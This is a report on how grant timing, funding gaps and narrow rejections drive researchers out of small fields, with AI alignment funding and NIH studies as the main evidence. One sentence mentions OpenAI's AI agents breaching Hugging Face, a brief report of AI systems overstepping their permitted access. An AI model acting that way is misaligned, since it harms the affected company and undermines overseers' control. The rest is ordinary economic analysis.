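# Funding uncertainty and researcher attrition in small scientific fields, with AI safety as the main case

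## What is funding uncertainty, and who pays for alignment research?

In research, funding uncertainty means not knowing whether money will come, when it will come or how long it will last. Many scientists live with it for much of their careers because their pay comes from fixed-term grants. Some leave, and the concern is that late or interrupted funding pushes out people whose work was good enough to keep.

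In a large field, a scientist who loses a funder can usually apply to several others. A small field may have only a handful of funders willing to consider the proposal, so a slow decision by one of them can determine whether the scientist stays. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is one such field, though its funding changed substantially during 2026.

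### How a research grant works

A grant starts with an application that sets out a plan, a budget and the people who will do the work. Reviewers score or rank the applications, and the funder decides how many it can afford to fund. Finance and legal staff then settle the terms before any money is paid. The money usually goes to an institution, such as a university, rather than to the researcher. Someone without an institution may need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money on their behalf. The researcher does the work, reports on it and applies again well before the grant ends. The best-known grant of this type is the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It usually lasts four to five years, and its holder must compete again to renew it.

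The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to alignment and related causes, gives a sense of the calendar. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on April 22, and it expected to announce recommendations in September. A full round takes six to eight months, and payment for the round follows the announcement. Earlier grantees must submit a new application, and the reviewers change from round to round. A group living on a one-year grant from such a round would therefore have to apply again four to six months into the year, before it had much to show for the first grant. (The fund also makes faster "speculation grants," which most approved organizations receive within a month.)

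Researchers use the term "soft money" for pay that depends on grants and ends when they end. In a typical university laboratory, the university pays at least part of the professor's salary from its own budget, while the postdoctoral researchers and technicians live on soft money. At a nonprofit funded by donations, everyone may be on soft money, including the director.

When a grant lapses, salaries are usually the first expense to go. The laboratory has already paid for its equipment and would raise little by selling it. Salaries fall due every month and are a large part of the budget. On tax returns from the early 2020s, wages came to roughly 60 percent of spending at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 30 percent at Redwood Research, both alignment nonprofits. Employers also tend to write grant-funded contracts to expire with the grant, so nobody has to decide to dismiss anyone.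 These cuts are hard to reverse because, unlike idle equipment, a person who has taken another job may not be available four months later.

### Four events that look alike

Suppose a researcher's grant ends on June 30. In January she applied for another, to start on July 1, and the funder promised an answer by May 15. Her plans can go wrong in four ways.

| Event | What happens | What she knows on May 15 |
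|---|---|---|
| Late decision | The answer is yes, but it arrives on June 25 | Nothing |
| Gap between grants | The answer is yes and on time, but the money starts on October 1 | She faces three months without pay, and then has a grant |
| Rejection | The answer is no, and on time | She needs another funder or another job, and has six weeks to look |
| Cut to the whole budget | In April the funder halves the number of grants it will make | Her chances have fallen, and so have those of everyone she competes with |

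The late decision creates funding uncertainty without a gap. She loses no pay, but for six weeks she cannot tell whether to look for other work, and if a firm offer comes on June 1 she may well take it. The gap leaves her little to be uncertain about, and whether she gets through it depends mostly on her savings and her employer's. A budget cut, unlike a rejection, carries no information about her work, and it sends many people looking for the same few jobs at once.

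In practice these events overlap, which makes their effects hard to measure. For example, a scientist's renewal can be rejected, and her revised proposal can succeed some months after the old money has run out. If she leaves during those months, the records will show a gap, but the cause may have been the rejection or whatever weakness the reviewers saw. This problem arises in studies of NIH grants. First-time applicants can suffer from a late decision but not from a gap, since they have no earlier grant to run out, so evidence about gaps among established scientists may not apply to a field full of newcomers.

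### Leaving what, exactly?

"Attrition" is just as ambiguous. A researcher may leave a job for a similar one in the same city. She may leave the field, as when someone trained in alignment moves to computational biology, or leave research altogether to teach in a school. She may also continue the same work in another country, which is a loss only to the government that trained her. A funder's records rarely distinguish these cases. They usually show only that someone has stopped applying, and that person has to be traced to find out why.

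In alignment, the most awkward case is a move from a nonprofit to a safety team at an AI company. The nonprofit loses an employee, but the field may lose nothing, since the same person may be working on the same problem with better pay and more computing power. However, a company can decline to publish results or move its staff onto products, and some work requires an outsider. After OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A Redwood researcher who had joined OpenAI a month earlier would still have counted as a safety researcher, but would no longer have been independent of OpenAI.

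The field can lose some people before they join it. EA Funds, a grantmaker that grew out of the effective altruism movement, warned in 2026 that applicants who cannot get funding in time may choose safer options, such as a PhD or a job that may do less good. An applicant who starts a PhD on an alignment topic stays in the field, unlike one who takes a job in a bank. Many of these applicants have never held an alignment job, so a count of people leaving the field would not include them. The warning is plausible, but EA Funds gave no figures for how often this happens, and it was raising money for a new fund at the time.

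### How many people do alignment research, and who employs them?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some study the internal workings of models, which is called interpretability. Others design ways to help people check work they could not easily judge on their own, or test whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers misuse, security, and the policy work usually called AI governance. Funders and people who estimate the size of the field mostly use the wider term, so there are no good figures for alignment alone.

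The latest broad estimate, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance, advocacy and other nontechnical work. The comparable total for 2022 was about 400. These numbers are rough because they are based on a list of organizations and a guess at the staff of each. The technical list includes one nonprofit twice, which inflates the count, but the total is probably still too low because the method misses people who do safety research at places that do not advertise themselves as safety organizations. An automated classification identified roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and only about 600 of them had a verifiable tie to a known safety organization or funder.

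A fuller count may be coming. In spring 2026 MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, paid a contractor to find every organization in the field and estimate its headcount and spending. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), describe several difficulties. One person appeared in a senior position at four organizations. One organization passes on other people's grants, so its budget is easy to count twice. Contractors, including the one doing the count, tend to be left out. There is even less public evidence for AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate from how the companies staff their teams and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, the same order of magnitude as the 2025 figure for technical work.

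Of the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 estimate, about 90 worked at four large companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and about 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the others were at nonprofits, university groups and start-ups. Independent researchers, who have no employer and live on individual grants, hardly appear in such a list. Companies pay their safety teams out of revenue and investment, and a government institute pays its staff out of a public budget. Both can cut jobs, but neither has to wait for a grant decision each year. The people most exposed to funding uncertainty work at nonprofits, in grant-funded university jobs, or on their own. They probably number in the hundreds, but nobody has counted them properly.

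### Who pays?

The largest grants come from foundations. The main one is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, according to Stan. In 2026 it also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. A newer foundation, the OpenAI Foundation, lists "AI Resilience" among its first three priority programs.

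Small-grant funds give much smaller amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, averaging about $42,000. Together they were worth just under $35 million, slightly less than Redwood's one grant. The fund closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. The new fund's page lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and both individuals and organizations can apply at any time. A researcher who wants half a year's pay to finish a project would normally apply to a fund like this, since many large foundations do not make grants that small.

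In a pooled donor round, several donors share one set of applications and one set of evaluators. The clearest current example is Lightcone Commons, which expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold another roughly every three months. *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement that ended the Long-Term Future Fund, describes the method. Each evaluator ranks the projects by priority. Each donor then chooses which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give each. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away overall. If one donor has $8 million in the round and another has $2 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project, the first pays $80,000 and the second $20,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same procedure, but Tallinn is the only funder named for its 2026 round, so that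 round is not really a pool.

Governments play a smaller role in grantmaking for alignment research than in biomedicine. The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and funds outside ones through the Alignment Project, a grant program it announced in July 2025.

AI companies pay for alignment research mainly by hiring people to do it, though some also make grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The grants come as credits for Tinker, the company's tool for training models. Credits can make a project possible, but a researcher whose salary has run out cannot use them for living expenses.

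The field has fewer independent sources of money than it has grant programs. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and both he and Tallinn donate to Lightcone Commons. In 2022, about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. An applicant to four programs may therefore depend on two or three fortunes.

Those fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, as employees of the AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation plainly do. For now this helps the field. In September 2026, Stan reported that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic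 had done so by late November. But Chen also asked a group of people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. A crash of that size would be a cut to the whole budget in the sense above, and it would affect most of the field's private funders at once.

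### An example fund

A hypothetical fund that receives 100 applications and makes 30 grants of $35,000 each spends $1.05 million and turns 70 applicants away. Its proportions follow those of a real fund in the year to March 2023. Each grant would last six months for a researcher who costs $70,000 a year.

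## Do gaps in funding make scientists leave?

The best direct evidence comes from US biomedicine, where a renewed R01 grant sometimes starts weeks or months after the old one has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt et al., 2024) followed the staff of university laboratories through such renewals. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but about a fifth of the renewals came after a gap of more than 30 days, and the median length of these gaps was 88 days. In laboratories that depended on one R01, a gap raised the share of staff with no work in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent. A gap had no detectable effect in laboratories with several R01s.

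### Following people through tax records

The NIH's public database names the scientist who holds each grant, the principal investigator, but not the postdocs, students and technicians whom the grant pays. Tham and colleagues found those people in UMETRICS, a collection of universities' accounting records. The universities in it receive about a third of federal research money, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, a commentary on the study. Tham and colleagues then linked the staff to federal tax and earnings records, which cover both employees and the self-employed. Anyone with no US earnings in those records counts as not working in the US. The team looked for such people in the 2020 census and in publication records to learn where they had gone.

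The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in laboratories that had a funding gap to the change in those that did not. Comparing the two groups only after their grants expired would not be enough, because they may have differed beforehand. Following only the laboratories with a gap would not show how many people would have left anyway, as students graduate and postdocs find permanent jobs around the end of a grant. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method, but the resulting effect is the same size as the real one.

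| Staff with no US work | Year before the grant expires | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a gap | 4% | 11% | +7 points |
| Laboratories without a gap | 3% | 7% | +4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 3 points |

In the laboratories with a gap, the share rises by 7 points, from 4 percent to 11 percent. It rises by 4 points in the others, so the first group would probably have reached 8 percent without a gap. The estimated effect of the gap is the remaining 3 points, which is nearly 40 percent of 8.

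This reasoning relies on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount if every renewal had come on time. If the laboratories with a gap were instead already in trouble and would have seen a rise of 6 points even with on-time renewals, the true effect of the gap would be 1 point.

### Who stopped working, and where they went

Trainees (graduate students and postdocs) fared much worse than average. A gap raised their chance of having no US work by 6.1 percentage points, or about 60 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 10 in 100 to 16 in 100. Tham and colleagues found no effect on faculty. The difference makes sense because trainees depend more on grants for their pay. In *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023), an earlier study of the same kind of gap, a university grants administrator said that universities more readily pay for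 live animals and other essentials than for salaries. The administrator added that a graduate student may be able to teach or find another supervisor, but a postdoc would have to find a new job.

About half of the people whom a funding gap pushed out of US work appear to have left the country permanently, since they are missing from both the tax records and the 2020 census. They were also 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Scientists who continue their research abroad would normally keep publishing, so most of these people seem to have left research too, although these data can't distinguish them from people who joined company laboratories that publish little.

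Visas may explain some of the departures, because a foreign postdoc who loses a job may also lose the right to stay. They cannot explain all of them, since the effect on US-born staff was 3.5 points, slightly above the average for everyone. That is a little odd if half of those affected went abroad, and absence from the census does not prove emigration. Census takers miss some residents, and a person who spent 2020 overseas and came back in 2021 would count as having left permanently.

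People who stayed in paid US work after a gap also earned 20 percent less than their counterparts in continuously funded laboratories, and earnings fell most among trainees and other non-faculty staff. Gaps may have pushed some postdocs into well-paid industry jobs they should have taken earlier, but too few to raise average earnings.

In a July 2024 talk on the same research, Staudt, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the employment effect was about a third as large as the effect of motherhood among people with PhDs in the biological sciences. That is large for a few months' delay in a grant that eventually arrived, but the estimate is based on a small number of people. Laboratories with one R01 employed about 4,200 of the roughly 17,700 staff in the study. If a fifth of those 4,200 went through a gap, an effect of 3 percentage points is about 25 people, of whom a dozen or so left the country.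 Results for smaller groups, such as those split by place of birth, are therefore less reliable than the overall result.

### A second grant protects the staff

In laboratories with several R01s, Tham and colleagues found no change in employment after a funding gap. These laboratories employed about 13,500 of the people in the study, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. Employment probably held steady because the head of such a laboratory can move a postdoc onto a different project's grant for three months and move her back when the renewal arrives.

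Tham's earlier study shows this in teams' spending records. It followed monthly spending around 356 renewals by scientists with one R01 and 693 by scientists with several. The typical team with one R01 paid four people and had about $17,000 a month in direct spending, some $14,000 of it on labor. Over 16 months, beginning three months before the old grant expired, teams with one R01 and a gap in funding spent 52 percent less than those without a gap, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Just after the grant expired, they were paying 87 percent fewer people from their NIH grants, compared with 22 percent fewer in teams with several R01s. Total spending in the teams with several R01s held steady on average.

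Spending by teams with and without a funding gap starts to diverge before any money has run out, probably because the teams without a gap already know their renewal is coming. The NIH lets teams spend against a new grant up to 90 days before it starts, and the administrator said they do so "quite often." An early decision therefore helps a laboratory even if the payment date stays the same. Teams with a gap took about nine months after their old grant expired to catch up with the others, and they needed about three months after the new grant began to return to normal spending.

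The drop of over 90 percent is an average across many teams that stopped spending from their grants altogether and a substantial number that carried on much as before, so it does not describe a typical laboratory. Tham also calculated the percentages using a transformation similar to a logarithm, which makes them less accurate for amounts close to zero. The number is best read as evidence that a funding gap brings many small teams to a halt.

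The number of people on the payroll fell by 87 percent, but the share with no US work rose by only 3 points, so most people who drop off a grant evidently find other pay or come back when the money does. A year after expiry, postdocs from single-R01 teams with a gap were still 13 points less likely to be on any grant than those from teams without one. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff. Some of them will have moved to university funds or to jobs elsewhere, which grant accounts do not record. Tham found no clear effect on the number of papers the principal investigators published, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Laboratories may be able to write up old results during a gap, and the gap may harm the people who lose their pay more than it reduces the laboratory's publications.

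Late renewals lead to extra departures only in laboratories without another R01, which also makes it more likely that funding gaps cause people to leave. If the NIH were just slower to renew the grants of weaker scientists, whose staff were already leaving, we would expect extra departures whether or not the laboratory had another R01. The test is imperfect, because scientists with several R01s run larger teams and may be better at keeping people for other reasons.

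Most NIH investigators hold just one research project grant. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* (Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) cites figures of 62 to 73 percent, depending on career stage. An independent alignment researcher with one grant is even more exposed to a funding gap, because they have no department to offer them teaching and no colleague's grant to move to.

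### Longer gaps do no more harm

Tham and colleagues found a smaller effect for longer funding gaps, the opposite of what one would expect. Gaps of 31 to 90 days raised the share of staff without US work by 4.5 percentage points, while gaps of more than 90 days raised it by 1.1 points.

Some of that difference is probably chance. On the rough numbers above, each group contains about 400 people, and the two estimates differ by the equivalent of about 14 of them. That is too few to conclude that long gaps are safer than short ones, but harm does not seem to grow steadily with the length of the gap. This is surprising because longer gaps led to deeper spending cuts and slower recoveries in Tham's earlier study. When a gap lasted more than 90 days, even laboratories with several R01s spent 73 percent less in their worst month.

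One explanation is that people decide before they know how long the gap will be. In the month her grant expires, a postdoc cannot tell whether the renewal will arrive in five weeks, in seven months or not at all. If she accepts another job that month, the length of the gap cannot affect her choice. If this explanation is right, the uncertainty does more harm than the missing pay, and a funder would keep more people by giving a firm answer early than by shortening the gap from five months to three.

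Alternatively, heads of laboratories may see a long gap coming and arrange cover for their staff, but try to wait out a short one and lose people. The tax records do not distinguish between these explanations. A skeptic could also object that if gaps caused departures, longer gaps should cause more of them, and they do not. That objection has some force, but less if the harm comes from the shock of reaching the expiry date without an answer, which is much the same for everyone.

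### Five percent of what?

Tham and colleagues estimate that funding delays account for about 5 percent of all US nonemployment among the research staff in their data. The calculation is short. A gap adds 0.03 to the chance of having no US work, about 0.2 of renewals involve a gap, and 0.125 of staff have no US work for any reason:

0.03 × 0.2 ÷ 0.125 = 0.048

(The 40 percent increase implies a lower starting rate, about 7.5 percent, so the two figures do not share a baseline.)

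The estimate that gaps account for 5 percent of nonemployment is reasonable for people who depend on a single R01, but it looks too high for the study's scientific workforce as a whole. The 3-point effect behind it applies only to laboratories with one R01, which employed slightly less than a quarter of the staff. If gaps have no effect on staff in other laboratories, the average effect for all staff is closer to 0.7 points. Gaps would then account for about 1 percent of nonemployment, assuming that the 12.5 percent rate applies to both kinds of laboratory.

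The national figure could lie between the two. Gillen and colleagues note that most investigators hold one grant, but about two-thirds of the renewals in Tham's earlier study belonged to scientists with several R01s. If the later sample has a similar mix, it includes too many scientists protected by other grants to be nationally representative.

### Is the gap really the cause?

Much of the delay in renewing grants has nothing to do with the science. The US fiscal year begins on October 1, and Congress has usually not passed a budget by then. The NIH may hold back new and renewed grants until later in the year because it doesn't know how much it will have to spend. Its institutes handle this differently. In fiscal year 1996, when the federal government shut down twice, more than 40 percent of renewals at the National Cancer Institute came over 30 days late, compared with just over 10 percent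 at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, according to Tham. Differences in the quality of the two institutes' scientists probably don't explain so large a gap.

But an institute short of money still has to choose which grants to renew first, and, as Tham acknowledges, it may well choose the ones it thinks best. Some gaps also follow a rejected first application, and staff may be leaving because of the rejection rather than the gap. Expected departures could even cause gaps, since a scientist whose postdocs are about to move on has less reason to hurry with a renewal.

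However, laboratories with and without a gap had similar mixes of occupations, demographics and research output beforehand. In Tham's earlier study, the two groups also had similar amounts of funding, and the scientists who later had a gap were not already publishing less. These similarities make parallel trends more plausible but do not prove them, because reviewers read the proposals, which can be weak in ways that do not appear in past publications or budgets. Studies of near misses address this problem more directly by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line.

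Having no US earnings is also a crude measure of leaving science. It covers a technician who starts medical school, a new parent at home and a postdoc who has moved to Germany. A graduate student who switches from wages to a fellowship stipend might also disappear from wage records while working in the same lab. Such cases affect the estimate only if a funding gap makes them more common, which is quite possible, because someone whose salary is about to stop has good reason to look for a fellowship. The census and publication records are most useful for the half who seem to have gone abroad, and much less so for the half who stayed in the US.

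### The laboratories outside the comparison

Tham and colleagues included only grants that the NIH renewed in the fiscal year they expired. They left out scientists whose grants were renewed a year later or never, who probably lose more staff than those in the study.

Such interruptions can last much longer than 88 days. Gillen and colleagues tracked investigators in clinical departments from 2011 to 2021 and counted the years each spent without any NIH grant. In the best-funded quarter, 27 percent went at least one year without a grant, compared with 75 percent in the worst-funded quarter. Those who had a gap went without for two to three years on average. These figures understate the problem because they cover only people who had NIH funding in both 2011 and 2021, which excludes anyone who lost it and had not regained it by 2021. But some of the people counted may have had money from a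 foundation or chosen to spend those years treating patients.

Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who received their first R01 or a similar grant from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43 percent had failed to win another, and these scientists stopped applying to the NIH for major grants after five years on average, about when a first grant ends. One in eight of the whole group never applied again. Scientists who stopped applying did not necessarily leave research.

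The scientists who failed to win another grant don't belong in the count of people lost to funding gaps. They had worse review scores on their first grant, and reviewers more often judged their later applications uncompetitive. Some of them lost their funding because their proposals were weaker, as is supposed to happen in a competitive system. Nobody has measured how many of the people working for them, who had no control over the application, left science as a result.

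The comparison group gives another reason to think the 3-point estimate is too low. It consists of laboratories whose renewal came within 30 days of expiry. People there also spent months not knowing whether the renewal would come, and some of them presumably left for safer jobs. The method subtracts those departures from the measured effect. Tham and colleagues themselves expect the combined effect of gaps and uncertainty to be larger than 3 points.

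Grant funding can be unpredictable even for successful scientists. A researcher quoted by Good Science Project applied for ten R01s in one year and won none, then won three the next year with revised applications. A postdoc could reasonably have left that laboratory in the first year and regretted it in the second.

### What has happened since

In June 2026 the economics index RePEc still listed Tham and colleagues' study as a working paper, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with another funder's grants. Newer research is about the upheaval at the NIH that began in early 2025, a much larger shock than a late renewal.

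Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus*, surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These results fit the idea that uncertainty alone can drive people away, since many of the respondents presumably still had their funding. But the results are only intentions, and respondents were recalling their earlier feelings just after a fright. The Association of American Universities pointed out in its account of the survey that the government was also tightening the vetting of foreign students at the time, so grants may not explain all of the change.

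There is some evidence that researchers have actually left. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a survey of 1,000 NIH-supported researchers in which 13 percent said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries because of changes in NIH funding. Because the figure reflects laboratories that lost anyone, it doesn't show the rate at which individuals left. It also relies on respondents' own views of why their colleagues left.

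The canceled grants may eventually provide a stronger test than late renewals did. Between February and August 2025, the NIH terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534 partway through, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). Many of these projects had passed peer review and were already under way, so a poor renewal application cannot explain why their staff lost funding. But the cuts were far from random. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) found that they fell disproportionately on early-career scientists, who are more likely to leave in any case. Oliveira and colleagues also caution that the available data cannot yet show how the terminations affected people's careers.

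## Does a narrow rejection drive good scientists out?

In studies in the United States and the Netherlands, young scientists who narrowly missed a grant were less likely to apply for another than those who narrowly won one, even when the two groups had equally good records beforehand. It is much less clear that those who stop applying also leave research.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

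Suppose the example fund ranks its 100 applicants and gives grants to the top 30. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would reveal little about the effect of a grant, because the winners were probably already better researchers. But the applicants ranked 29th and 30th are probably much like those ranked 31st and 32nd, and different reviewers could easily have reversed their order. If, over many rounds, people just below the cutoff leave more often than people just above it, the missing grant is the likely cause.

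Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They plot an outcome, such as the share of applicants who leave, against the applicants' scores and look for a sudden jump at the funding line. Ability should change only gradually with score, so it cannot explain a jump. Close to the line, chance variation in reviewers' scores decides who gets funded almost as randomly as a coin toss would in a true experiment.

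Funders sometimes skip a proposal above the line or rescue one below it. Researchers correct for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of a grant = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the chance of funding

Suppose that among applicants just above the funding line, 90 percent get a grant and 20 percent leave, while among those just below it, 10 percent get a grant and 28 percent leave. The share who leave differs by 8 percentage points and the share funded by 80, so a grant lowers the chance of leaving by 8 ÷ 0.8, or 10 percentage points.

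The method is unreliable if applicants can manipulate their own scores to cross the funding line, or if the funder departs from the ranking too often. Ginther and Heggeness warn in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* that it does not suit many funding schemes. It also measures the effect only for people near the line, and someone ranked 80th may react quite differently to rejection.

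### Near misses at the NIH

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applied this method to R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The funding line varied by year and review panel, so they inferred it from the third-worst score that still won a grant (Wang and colleagues' preprint). This gave them 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses within five points of the line, on a scale from 100 to 500. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of 11 measures, including past publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions.

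The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points, or nearly 80 of the 623. Most of the difference appeared within a year. It was still 11.8 points in year seven, after the winners' first grants would normally have ended, and then it shrank.

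In this study, a scientist "disappeared" if they never again applied for or held an NIH grant during the years covered by the data. Scientists who moved to a company, relied on foundation funding or joined a colleague's project would count the same as those who gave up science, so the number who left research altogether was presumably smaller.

The near misses who stayed did surprisingly well. Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners who stayed. The two groups published about as many papers per person. The near misses received only $290,000 less from the NIH in that period, much less than the value of an R01, so many of them must have won another grant fairly soon, and for those people the near miss probably just delayed their funding.

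### Did rejection make them better?

The loss of weaker scientists after a rejection does not fully explain why the near misses who stayed did better than the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the winners' group equally selective. For example, if 80 of 100 narrow winners stayed but only 68 of 100 near misses did, the test would remove 12 of the remaining winners, those whose later work had the worst record of highly cited papers. If attrition alone explained the difference, this should close or reverse it, but the near misses still did better.

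Wang and colleagues also checked whether the near misses had found better-known collaborators, switched to fashionable topics, done more novel work or changed institutions more often. None of these explained the result. The researchers concluded that failure may improve people who persevere, but added that nobody should deliberately put obstacles in young scientists' way.

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 programs at six funders. They found the same pattern but doubted that rejection caused it. Suppose rejected applicants try again only if their research goes well in the meantime, while winners apply again regardless. The near misses who remain are then the best 68 of 100, while the remaining winners are a random 80 of 100. Removing the worst 12 winners leaves the best 68 of 80, a less select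 group than the best 68 of 100. The near misses would look better even if they had learned nothing from rejection.

The claim that rejection makes scientists better is doubtful for other reasons too. The advantage showed up over five years but not over ten, and a reviewer of Traag and colleagues' study pointed out that it seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. However, Wang and colleagues still found an advantage when they counted everyone who had kept publishing, whether or not they had applied for another grant. The finding that rejection makes more scientists disappear from a funder's records does not depend on whether it also makes scientists better.

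### In the Netherlands, the losers stopped applying

A Dutch study helps show what disappearing may mean. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a national program that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The program awarded grants strictly in order of score. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

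| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the program's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much from the main Dutch and European grant competitions as the narrow losers. The difference was about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. The first grant had no visible effect on publications or citations, so better research does not seem to explain the winners' later success.

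The earlier losers won fewer mid-career grants partly because they applied less often. Among applicants, about 44 percent of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25 percent success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10 percent, closing almost a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier grant, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

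Bol and colleagues found that the losers left academia or moved abroad no more often than the winners. They stayed but stopped competing for grants. Some of the Americans who disappeared from the NIH's records may have done the same. A Dutch scientist with a university post can give up on grants and still do some research, though their career will advance more slowly. An independent alignment researcher has no such post, so giving up on grants could easily mean leaving the field.

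### Fellowships, and what losers gain

Postdoctoral fellowships also seem to keep people in NIH-funded research. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) studied people who applied for an NIH fellowship between 1996 and 2008. Winning one raised the chance of later NIH research funding by 6 to 8 percentage points, and of an R01 by 5 to 6 points. Some NIH institutes pass over high-ranked applicants who do not suit their priorities, so Heggeness and colleagues compared winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds, rather than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff. This method leaves more room for unobserved differences between the groups to affect the results.

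These effects are smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because being turned down for a fellowship does less damage. Rejected applicants can often take a postdoc job on their mentor's grant, apply to a foundation or submit a revised proposal.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of the UK Medical Research Council's early-career competitions. Winners later raised more research money than similar losers. They did not publish more or receive more citations overall, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. The study left out 45 rejected applicants, a tenth of everyone rejected at that stage, because they had won an early-career award from another funder. Excluding them probably makes losing look worse than it was, because it removes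 the losers who recovered best. In a field with fewer funders, a smaller share of rejected applicants would probably win another award.

IZA, a labor-economics institute, describes a study of European Research Council grants, which are large awards to individual scientists. Among applicants close to the funding line, the study found no significant benefit from winning a grant.

Even losing applicants may benefit from applying. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, studied 775 applicants to a Swiss program for joint projects and matched them with similar scientists who had not applied. After applying, the applicants published more, and in journals with a higher average impact factor, whether or not they won. They also wrote more papers with their co-applicants. Winning a grant had no additional effect on individual output. But citations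 per paper fell, which Ayoubi and colleagues attribute to scientists entering fields where they were not yet known.

This is more reassuring for a professor with a rejected proposal than for a postdoc whose salary depended on it. The Swiss applicants were on average more than 18 years into their research careers, and most were associate or full professors. They could use the ideas and contacts from a failed proposal because they still had jobs. Scientists may also apply when they already have a promising project and willing partners, in which case some of the extra papers would have appeared anyway. Ayoubi and colleagues tried to correct for this, but that is difficult with data on past careers.

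### Is some attrition just useful sorting?

Some departures are no loss to science, since grants are scarce, some people are better at research than others, and a scientist who leaves early may do more good elsewhere. On this view, attrition largely results from competition for grants working as it should. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that rewarding the best researchers benefits science, but suggests that past winners may have a larger advantage than their ability justifies.

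There is good evidence that weaker researchers are more likely to leave. In Wang and colleagues' data, scientists who disappeared had weaker earlier records than those who stayed, among both winners and near misses. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) found that the number of first-author papers predicted who would leave academia better than any other factor it examined, especially four or five years into a career. In machine learning, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that authors who stopped publishing at two leading conferences were mostly junior, with few papers and little influence. Reviewers can also recognize some ability in advance. Ginther and Heggeness found that peer-review scores for NIH fellowships predicted later research independence better than the choices of program staff did.

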